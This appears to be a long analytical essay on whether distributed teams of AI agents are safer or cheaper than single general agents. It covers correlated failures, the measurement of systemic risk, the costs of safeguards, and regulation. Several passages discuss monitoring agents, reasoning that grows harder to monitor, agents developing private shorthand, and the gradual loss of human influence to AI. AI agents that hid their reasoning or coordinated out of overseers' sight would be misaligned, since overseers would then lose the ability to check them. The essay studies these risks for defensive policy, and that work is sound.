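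How easily a risk is seen also depends on the kind of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses how insurers could cover AI agents, notes that most application developers keep a backup model from a different provider. If one provider has an outage, the developer notices at once and switches. A backup gives much less protection against an error that both models make, because the developer gets no signal to switch.

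### Sudden crashes and slow changes

Financial markets had this problem long before language models. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged, briefly wiping out nearly $1 trillion in market value, and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to an already nervous market in which one investment fund used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each program was performing its own task. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Although the exchanges had records of the trades, the regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation.

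In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded. With accurate or harmlessly vague information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of trading grew. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, telling them that the official estimate of the value was 25–30% too high. With only language models and the market maker trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with traders who bought and sold at random.

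The commentary told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how readily they follow bad advice. Even so, a regulator who tested the models only with good information could miss this effect, because they would then appear only to steady the market. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models reacted more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference.

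Other harms never cause a crash that would prompt an investigation. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview a quarter of the applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of people would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections are reasonable, since some applicants suit the job better than others. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject may not get an interview anywhere. No employer could see this from its own records, which would show that it interviewed a quarter of applicants as usual.

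Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles, each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, but institutions lose a reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the laws meant to protect those workers. People might permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

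Critics reply that AI systems that really served their users would warn them if they were losing influence, and people could respond while they still had votes and property. On this view, the main dangers are still misaligned AI and power grabs by people. The argument is reassuring only if people can act on the warning. A company that kept its human staff could lose business to one that didn't, even if both understood that people were losing influence. But voters can pass laws that bind both companies, so that loss isn't inevitable.

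This argument doesn't clearly favour either kind of architecture, because a general agent can replace an official just as a team of specialists can. But replacement by many specialists would be harder to notice. A government that handed a whole ministry to one AI system would face questions in parliament, while thousands of small decisions to delegate work might never attract attention.

### How visible a single model is

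Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, are still far from being able to see what a single model is thinking. Opponents of distributed AI would have a much better case if they could. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain its models completely by breaking them down into understandable parts, but this proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrated on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

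Partial methods are doing better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Lindsey reports that Anthropic is starting to base monitors for deployed models on tools of this type, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These tools are becoming more important because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This trend affects planners inside networks as well as monolithic agents.

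Reading models' internal activity doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the models' written answers, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from about 13% to 9%. The drop came entirely from greater accuracy, and the errors were at least as correlated as before.

How easy risk is to see depends more on who has access to the agents than on how many there are. A company that builds a product from its own models can monitor their internal activity and also read the messages between them. Those messages are evidence it wouldn't have with a single agent, so distribution can make risk easier to see if the company looks. In an open market, each company might see only the inside of its own agents and the messages that reach them, which will probably make risk harder to see unless companies share what they find.

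### Signs that systemic risk is building up

An operator can measure joint failure directly by planting known faults in ordinary work and counting how many get past every checker. If none of 150 planted faults gets through, the operator can be about 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted faults, again with none getting through. The planted faults have to resemble the real ones, or the test will underestimate the failure rate.

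Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that can detect shared errors without an answer key. The operator gives two checkers a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. The test finds only a minimum, because it misses cases where both checkers accept only the false statement. In the researchers' comparison of written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could show that at least 11% were false.

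Other measurements would follow the network as a whole:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of agents that depend on the same model, prompt template, tool or document collection | One fault could affect a growing part of the network |
| How similarly different models act when they receive the same misleading information | Their actions become more alike |
| Contacts between agents that are supposed to work separately | Any unexplained contact |
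| How well a new reader can predict an agent's next action from the messages it receives | Predictions get worse, which suggests private shorthand |
| Time between the first sign of trouble and a decision by someone who can stop the agents | The delay grows, or nobody has that authority |
| Share of people whom every provider turns away | The share rises although each provider's own rejection rate stays the same |

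*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that a bank assume agents built on the same model will fail together, and not treat having many of them as reducing its risk. Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit how similarly groups of models behave, much as financial regulators already look for risks shared by several institutions.

The delay before anyone acts may be the easiest of these to improve. In OpenAI's case, nearly eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July that led to the discovery. The company now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

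A company can collect most of these figures for its own agents, but measuring dependencies and rejections across a market requires data from many companies. Insurers have a commercial reason to ask for some of that data, because a fault in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer can't price that risk without knowing how many of its customers use the model.

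## What distributed designs cost in performance and money

Planted faults, independent monitors and records of who depends on which model all cost money, and a company whose rivals do without them may decide it can't afford them. The competitiveness cost of a safer design is the performance, speed or money that a developer gives up by choosing it. Developers will abandon distributed designs if this cost is too high, and will adopt them without encouragement if they outperform a single agent. Advocates can make the most difference when the safer design costs only a little more, or when developers want the agents but not the safeguards.

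### Cheap specialists or one strong generalist

The patchwork AGI hypothesis rests partly on the forecast that most work will go to cheap specialised models instead of expensive frontier models. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models might still be slightly cheaper even if frontier models became much cheaper. In that case, how soon a dense network of agents appears would depend on how easily businesses can hand work to agents. When companies adopted electricity and computers, measured productivity dipped at first because they had to reorganise before they gained much.

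Others predict instead that each stronger general model will take over jobs that used to need a specialist, which is one reason they expect a shift toward unified agents.

A fair price comparison between a team of specialists and one general agent has to include the cost of coordination. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Claude Research, Anthropic's multi-agent research tool, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat. At 3.75 times the tokens, the team is cheaper only if the specialists' price per token is less than about 27% of the general model's.

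A team of agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol might cost less than one GPT-6 Astra agent, since Sol costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks. If the same ratio applied to each token, the team would cost about 54% as much as the Astra agent, while a single Sol agent would cost only 14% as much. The saving comes from the cheaper model, and dividing the work among several agents reduces it.

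A company can also get most of the saving by routing, where it tries every job on the cheap model first and passes the failures to the expensive one. The cheap model costs 14% as much per job. If it fails on 30% of jobs and the company notices every failure, the average job costs 14% + 30% = 44% of the expensive model's price. Only one agent works on a job at a time, so there is no team to coordinate.

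OpenAI's routing of Dots is therefore weak evidence that cheaper models will work together as a network. Such a network makes economic sense only if teams do better or faster work.

### Teams and lone agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether teams of agents do better work than a lone agent. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tools and instructions were the same throughout, and the lone agent got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for a team's parallel work. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for five of the six sets of tasks.

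| Task | One agent | Separate agents, results pooled | Agents directed by an orchestrator | Agents that message one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

The run records show why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. A lone agent had to go through the sources one at a time and covered too few. In the Minecraft task, a lone agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks in the crafting grid. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already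 see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

Across all six sets of tasks, using a team of agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, but that average is a poor guide to any particular job. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a lone agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If that is right, it supports the forecast that general models will absorb the work, because with each new model a lone agent passes that threshold on more types of task.

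But the threshold is rough. Lone agents were well above it on office tasks, but agents that messaged one another still did slightly better. On the remaining set, command-line computer tasks, adding an orchestrator cut the success rate from 34% to 28%, even though lone agents were below the threshold. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and the software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination.

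*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found that many apparent gains from teamwork came from extra computing. Researchers had often compared a team of models with one attempt by one model. In 123 comparisons, the team beat the single attempt and the study also reported results for a lone model that made several attempts. The team's advantage disappeared against the repeated attempts in 53 of these. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

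Debate shows how much extra computing a team can use. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of single attempts:

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, r is 0.5 and the debate costs as much as 20 attempts. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues that the audit includes, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5%. A simple vote on the answers those agents gave before debating cost less than the debate and was right 74.7% of the time.

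Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of when discussion makes a group less accurate. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer correct it, while 10% of those with a right answer abandon it. If 60% start out right, the group gains 12 percentage points and loses 6. If 90% start out right, it gains 3 and loses 9. The gains and losses are equal when 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% start out right. The percentages are illustrative, but the model explains why discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

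### What is lost at each hand-off

Dividing a job that has to happen in order creates a different problem. An agent knows everything it has read and worked out, but its colleague receives only a message. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, express this with a standard result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

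Y is the correct answer, C is everything the lone agent can see, and M is the message made from C. I measures how much information one variable contains about another. M can't contain more information about Y than C does, so an ideal reader would always do at least as well with C as with M.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, giving a lone agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for thinking. With 500 tokens, the lone agent averaged 39.0%, two debating agents 38.0% and a chain of agents 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, the chain did better than the lone agent (36.4% against 29.0%), but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully. Some teams also outperformed the lone agent at 500 tokens. On one set of questions, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% alone and 66% in a chain. Tran and Kiela attribute some of the Gemini teams' advantage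 to poor control of the token budget, because a lone Gemini agent tended to stop thinking well before it reached the limit.

Small losses of information compound over a chain of hand-offs. If each hand-off preserves 95% of the relevant information, about 77% (0.95⁵) is left after five. A checker that compared each message with the sender's material and restored four fifths of what was missing would cut the loss per hand-off to 1%, leaving about 95% (0.99⁵) after five.

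| Hand-offs | Left without a checker | Left with a checker | Extra calls for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 20 |

A chain with five hand-offs has six agents, so checking each hand-off raises the number of calls from six to at least 11. The fidelity and repair rates are assumptions. A checker prone to the same mistakes as the sender would repair fewer errors, and one given only the message would have nothing to compare it with.

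Parallel work avoids most of this loss. If five agents each study a different source and report to an orchestrator, each finding passes through one hand-off, so on average 95% of the information arrives. A mistake in one report also leaves the other four intact, whereas in a chain every later agent has to build on it.

Hand-offs can even help on long jobs, where a single agent's prompt becomes cluttered. The inequality applies to ideal readers, but a real model may do better with a short message that keeps the right facts than with the full record. Whether splitting a long job improves the results depends on whether models make more mistakes when working from summaries or from the full record. Splitting would become less useful as models get better at handling long contexts, unless their summaries improve as much. Parallel work also saves time, as Epoch AI points out.

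### What larger teams have achieved

Anthropic compared the two ways of working by having agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, a job that divides easily. In one arrangement, 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents had their own virtual machines, a shared forum and identical instructions. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

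| | Coordinated swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic judged the swarm and the independent agents comparable per token when counting only flaws in the core code. The swarm looks three times as efficient when all flaws are counted, but about half of those it found were outside the core code, which was all the independent agents were assigned to search. Some of the swarm's advantage therefore came from being free to search anywhere, and a company could give independent agents that freedom too.

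The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a company that wants to miss fewer flaws might use both methods. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where one agent's discovery can help another decide what to look for and faster attacks leave defenders less time to respond.

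Swarms did much worse when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, and every game was poor. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. In a different test, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and it accepted 117.

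Better models may therefore make better teammates as well as better lone agents, which complicates the forecast that they will make teams unnecessary.

Developers have also reported successes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to produce 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel. This shows that a team of agents can finish a large project with little supervision, but it doesn't show that a single agent would have cost more.

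In September 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the successful team used a platform that kept statements separate from their proofs and described each statement in ordinary language so agents could find and reuse it. The work took about six billion output tokens.

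*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt at a proof, using 1,000 agents and ordinary tools. It took 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first attempt, and used a third as many output tokens. The additional agents can't explain all of the improvement, because the second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof.

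A team of agents can also grow past its most efficient size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, and that total token use kept rising as teams grew. The most efficient size will differ for other work, but a larger team's price can't be estimated by simply scaling up the price of a small one.

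### Do more agents add intelligence or only speed?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that large numbers of agents mainly add speed. They can solve many problems at once, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He also notes that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That comparison covers AI use in general, not just swarms, and experiments are only one measure of research. Naam says he has less data than he would like and will revise his view as more arrives.

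Simple probability supports part of his argument. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts have about a 10% chance and 100 have about a 63% chance. But more attempts don't help if none could ever succeed, so independent agents can solve harder problems only if at least one of them occasionally succeeds alone.

Communication could let one agent build on another's partial success. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory but no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team did as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with team size, though success rates were still no higher than about 8%. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

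Park and colleagues found larger practical gains on research tasks. Four agents compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best lone agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. The gains depended on enough computing power and a clear measure of progress. Without those, independent agents could do better.

These results are evidence against the general claim that agents add only speed, but they don't show that a million agents would keep improving. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay with an introduction, isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily. That may be a reason for developers to spend on a better model before adding agents.

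### The price of the safeguards

A team of agents already does financial research better than a single agent, so advocates of safer agent teams would not usually have to persuade a developer to divide that work. They would instead ask for logs, checks, varied models and limits on communication. Most comparisons measure the cost of dividing the work but not the separate cost of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Likely cost | Basis for the estimate |
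|---|---|---|
| Logging all messages | Storage, but no extra model calls | A guess from how logging works |
| An AI monitor that reads each message once | Up to about a seventh of the agents' bill, if its model costs a seventh as much | Illustrative calculation |
| Human approval | An hour on an eight-hour job with four 15-minute reviews, plus wages | Illustrative calculation |
| Routing all messages through an orchestrator | From 5 points of lost performance to a gain of 2 | Experiments with 2025 models |
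| Using models from several developers | The gap between the best model and its substitutes | Partly measured |

The last two columns of the table of success rates compare agents that work through an orchestrator with agents that talk freely. This comparison is close to a test of safety, although Kim and colleagues did not design it as one. An orchestrator gives the operator a single place to log or block messages. With an orchestrator, success rates were 5 points lower in planning, 4 lower in office tasks and 3 lower in web research, but 2 points higher in financial analysis and 1 higher in software repair. The orchestrator's overhead was also similar, at 285% above a lone agent compared with 263% for free communication.

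Stopping all communication between agents lowered performance much more. Across the five sets of tasks, isolated agents scored 5 to 16 points lower than agents that talked freely. Some of this loss came from pooling their results without checking them. Kim and colleagues also estimate that coordination failures multiplied wasted computation by 17.2 in isolated teams and by 4.4 in teams with an orchestrator. However, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a lone agent.

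Using varied models could lower performance if weaker models do the main work. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator averaged 79% with OpenAI's models, 74% with Google's and 64% with Anthropic's. A developer could avoid much of that loss by using its best model for the main work and another company's model as a checker, but it would still pay for the extra calls and for testing that model.

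Some safeguards also make a team work better. When Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each of the 1,000 agents its own sandbox solved that problem and also kept the agents apart. A software filter checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed every action. Martin's account shows that a very large team can do difficult work under these controls. But a comparison with the September run can't isolate the controls' effect on performance and cost, because the model and the starting material changed too.

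How much performance a team of agents can give up for safeguards depends on the task. In the financial experiments, an orchestrated team beat a lone agent by 28 points, so it could lose 5 points to safeguards and still perform better. In Minecraft planning, it was 29 points behind even without safeguards. An advocate who promoted teams for that kind of work would be asking developers to accept the losses from dividing the work as well as those from the safeguards, and customers who couldn't see the safety benefit would probably choose a cheaper rival.

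A single agent with an independent checker would avoid the drawbacks of dividing sequential work among several agents. For jobs that already suit a team, a developer could measure each safeguard's effect by running the same team with and without it and comparing completed work, total cost and waiting time. Advocates could then ask for the safeguards that improve safety the most while keeping all three at levels developers will accept.

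## Whether advocates could change the course of development

Developers might adopt a cheap safeguard if a customer, funder or regulator insisted on it, but most safety advocates are none of these. Some people doubt that even someone with that power could redirect AI. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago calls this view closer to faith than to a law. He wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy, which people promoted because the alternative did harm. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together.

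These replies show that steering development is possible in principle, but not that a few researchers and funders could change how companies design AI agents.

### When steering works

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *Differential technology development* that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandberg, a co-author of that paper, compares historical attempts to do so in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. The cases suggest that changing the course of development requires a real choice between technologies, influence before one of them becomes entrenched, and a safer option that can compete.

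Two technologies are a real fork if either could plausibly come first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and thinks having vaccines first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. By contrast, nobody could have built a telegraph before learning to use electricity. Agent teams and general agents are only partly a fork, because both run on the same language models. Advocates might influence how developers arrange those models, but they are unlikely to get developers to build agent teams instead of powerful general models.

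Timing is difficult because people rarely pay attention to a technology while it is still easy to influence, a problem that Sandberg, following David Collingridge, calls the Collingridge dilemma. Solar power shows how much an early start can matter. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings would cut it to about 11% of the original. An order for 1,000 modules doubles the total when the industry has shipped only 1,000, but after a million, the same percentage cut takes an order for another million.

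Agents already have millions of users, so if agent teams improve with use in a similar way, advocates are too late to make much difference by adding more. Tools for settling disputes between agents from different companies are much less developed, so a modest grant could do more there.

A safer technology also has to attract buyers who don't care about its safety. Solar power needed years of public support before it became competitive, and Sandberg warns that a shared vision is rarely enough by itself. He also expects steering development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI agents are a clear example of these.

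Nielsen (2024) thinks in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that it is often unclear which technologies reduce risk. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but critics feared that a country protected from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Nielsen wants several independent evaluators to keep reassessing any technology that funders promote as safe.

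Funders' independence matters because any one of them can act alone. Sandberg sees this as an advantage, since a good project can go ahead even if most funders wrongly reject it. But if a project is harmful and each of ten independent funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one pays for it is 65%.

### The calls to support language agents

People in AI safety have already considered promoting agents built from language models. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model prompt itself in a loop, became popular after its release in March 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini soon argued that such agents were safer than the alternatives, but did not recommend making them more capable. Others have recommended developing them. One proposal called for money and researchers to build agents with separate components for planning, memory and evaluation, partly to draw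 companies away from unitary agents. In 2024, another supporter suggested that alignment researchers should help make scaffolded reasoning work, and acknowledged that most of them would find this radical.

The most detailed argument that faster progress on language agents might be good had two parts. First, such agents work in steps that people can understand, and they reach a given level of ability with weaker models. Second, if companies neglected agents for years, they might later make many easy improvements at once, when the underlying models were more dangerous. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later.

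The researcher who made this argument guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. Time gained later would be worth perhaps twice as much, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying more attention. The benefit would then equal the cost:

0.5 days returned × 2 = 1 day lost

The researcher considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. The benefit would be 1.8 times the harm at 0.9 days, but only 0.4 times the harm at 0.2. The researcher leaned slightly towards thinking better agents were good for safety, but strongly discouraged people from building them for that reason, because companies would make the improvements anyway. Publishing accurate information about what agents could do seemed much more useful to the researcher, who guessed that the benefits would be five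 to ten times the harm from any acceleration.

Critics doubted that the readable steps would last. They expected companies to use reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for the result and lets it do more of the planning internally. One critic thought safety researchers should support only agents that kept their reasoning in separate, readable steps and weren't trained this way. The supporter who wanted help with scaffolded reasoning had the same fear but saw it as a reason to hurry, since companies would train planning into the model if scaffolding didn't become useful soon enough. Someone else replied that having more time before AGI was more clearly valuable than having a particular kind of agent.

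The critics were largely right about training, and much of the planning has moved from the scaffolding into the model. The supporters were partly right too, because models still write out much of their reasoning and agents still pass readable messages to each other.

Developers had a real choice between training methods, and the warnings came early enough to influence it. But a few companies controlled the training, and they had strong commercial reasons to choose the method that produced more capable agents. Anyone who had campaigned only for more language agents would have got them, but the agents would have lost some of the transparency that made them seem safe. Advocates therefore need to ask for the safety property itself, such as readable reasoning, and find someone who can require it.

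### Who could require a safer design

AI developers have the most direct influence because they decide how to train their models. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes a warning from Sandbrink and colleagues that making a technology safer may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead its development. Frontier models only partly meet that condition because the few companies that train them are rivals.

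Job candidates can sometimes spread good practices between rival companies. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good, but notes that candidates may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Still, a researcher with several job offers could easily ask each company whether it keeps its monitors' verdicts out of training.

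Companies also write the communication protocols. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025. These protocols make agents easier to connect, which has probably done more than any safety campaign to spread distributed designs, but they have done less to make those designs safe. Sandberg observes that the first technology in a market can set a standard that is hard for later ones to displace. Proof of an agent's owner should therefore be easier to add to a protocol now than after millions of agents depend on a version without it.

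Governments and foundations control research funding, which has already paid for studies of how agents fail together. Sandberg thinks academic researchers readily move to topics with new funding. Withholding money is less effective. In 1996, the US Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and states kept the field going. Advocates of safer agents can't outspend the AI industry, so they would do best to fund work that companies neglect, such as a fair comparison of agent teams with single agents.

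Large buyers have influence through procurement. A health service could require a full log of every agent's messages as a condition of its contract, without waiting for a new law. Forethought also recommends that armies buy from several independent AI developers. Buyers lose some of this influence when only one or two companies can do the job.

Payment companies could also impose conditions on agents, which can't buy much without a payment service. Sandberg describes how a 2006 US law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Some gamblers found ways around the law, but it prevented the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans. Payment companies could similarly refuse transactions from agents without a known owner, though this would not affect agents that never spend money.

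Courts and legislatures decide who is liable for harm. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability in place, with responsibility divided according to fault and no protection for a company merely because it followed safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough because companies' incentives don't match the public's.

Dividing responsibility by fault could work badly for networks of agents. If five companies' agents together cause a loss of $1 million, and the victim can trace only 40% of the fault, the victim would recover only $400,000 under a strict division. Companies that keep poor logs might even benefit. A legislature could reverse that incentive by presuming that a company without a log was at fault. Insurers could also charge such companies more, once they have enough past claims to set prices.

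### How the law counts agents

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models that pose "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale harm from very capable models, not for harm that arises from connections among agents. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that these duties start when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, but it assesses one model at a time. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also defines frontier models by training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

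These thresholds don't depend on how many agents use a model or what the agents can do together. The table applies the EU threshold to three hypothetical systems.

| System | Training computation | Does it cross the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent running one model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 1,000 agents running that model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, but the 1,000 agents count no more than one |
| Ten agents running ten different models | 5 × 10²⁴ each, 5 × 10²⁵ in total | No |

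The threshold therefore favours networks of small models over one large model, whether or not the networks are safer. It makes no difference for the many networks that run on frontier models, because the model's developer has the same duties whether the model runs alone or in a network.

The Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, according to their intended use. These rules should cover a hiring system whether it has one agent or twenty. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that classifying systems in advance this way works poorly for agents. For example, an agent network set up for general office work might start ranking job applicants because one employee asked it to.

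A network may never have been assessed as a whole, even if every part of it obeys the law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that no EU instrument requires anyone to classify the risks from systems whose parts each comply but behave unexpectedly together. It expects the technical standards for the Act to omit miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues describe. The EU also has codes of practice for the most capable models, but the paper considers them unlikely to cover these combined systems soon.

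Adding up the training computation of all the agents in a network would not solve the problem, because agents can join and leave at any time and many share a model. A better trigger might be what the network can do without human approval, such as spending more than a set amount or creating new agents.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. None is specifically about groups of agents, though some could cover them.

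The speed limit applies to individual models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If the law required a wait only for each new model, a company could later connect 1,000 copies of that model without waiting again. The larger group might do far more research than the copies evaluators had tested.

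Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Amodei wants them to have employee-like access, which could let them see how a company uses its agents together. Legislators could also require developers to test agents in the groups they will work in. This would be a small addition to a proposal that already includes testing, and advocates could ask for it without taking a position on whether AI should be distributed.

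Relying on a developer's own proposal has risks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's earlier essay on pacing by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf does think that regulation can change which uses of technology are profitable, so he objects to who writes the rules, not to steering development.

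### What chance of success would be enough

A simple calculation can show when promoting distributed designs would be worthwhile. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose success would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and the campaign would add 0.1 points by speeding up the development of agents, whether or not it succeeded. The campaign breaks even when:

chance of success × 3 = 0.1

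The chance of success therefore has to be more than about 3.3%, where success means the campaign causes a change that would not have happened otherwise. If companies were going to adopt distributed designs anyway, the campaign would get no credit for the benefit.

| Cut in risk if the campaign succeeds | Risk added by speeding up agents | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.01 points | 0.3% |
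| 3 points | 0.1 points | 3.3% |
| 3 points | 0.3 points | 10% |
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 10% |
| 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 33% |

A tenfold change in either input changes the answer tenfold. The added risk might even be zero if faster progress on agents now slowed AI progress later. But the benefit is more uncertain, because distributed designs might be more dangerous than the alternative.

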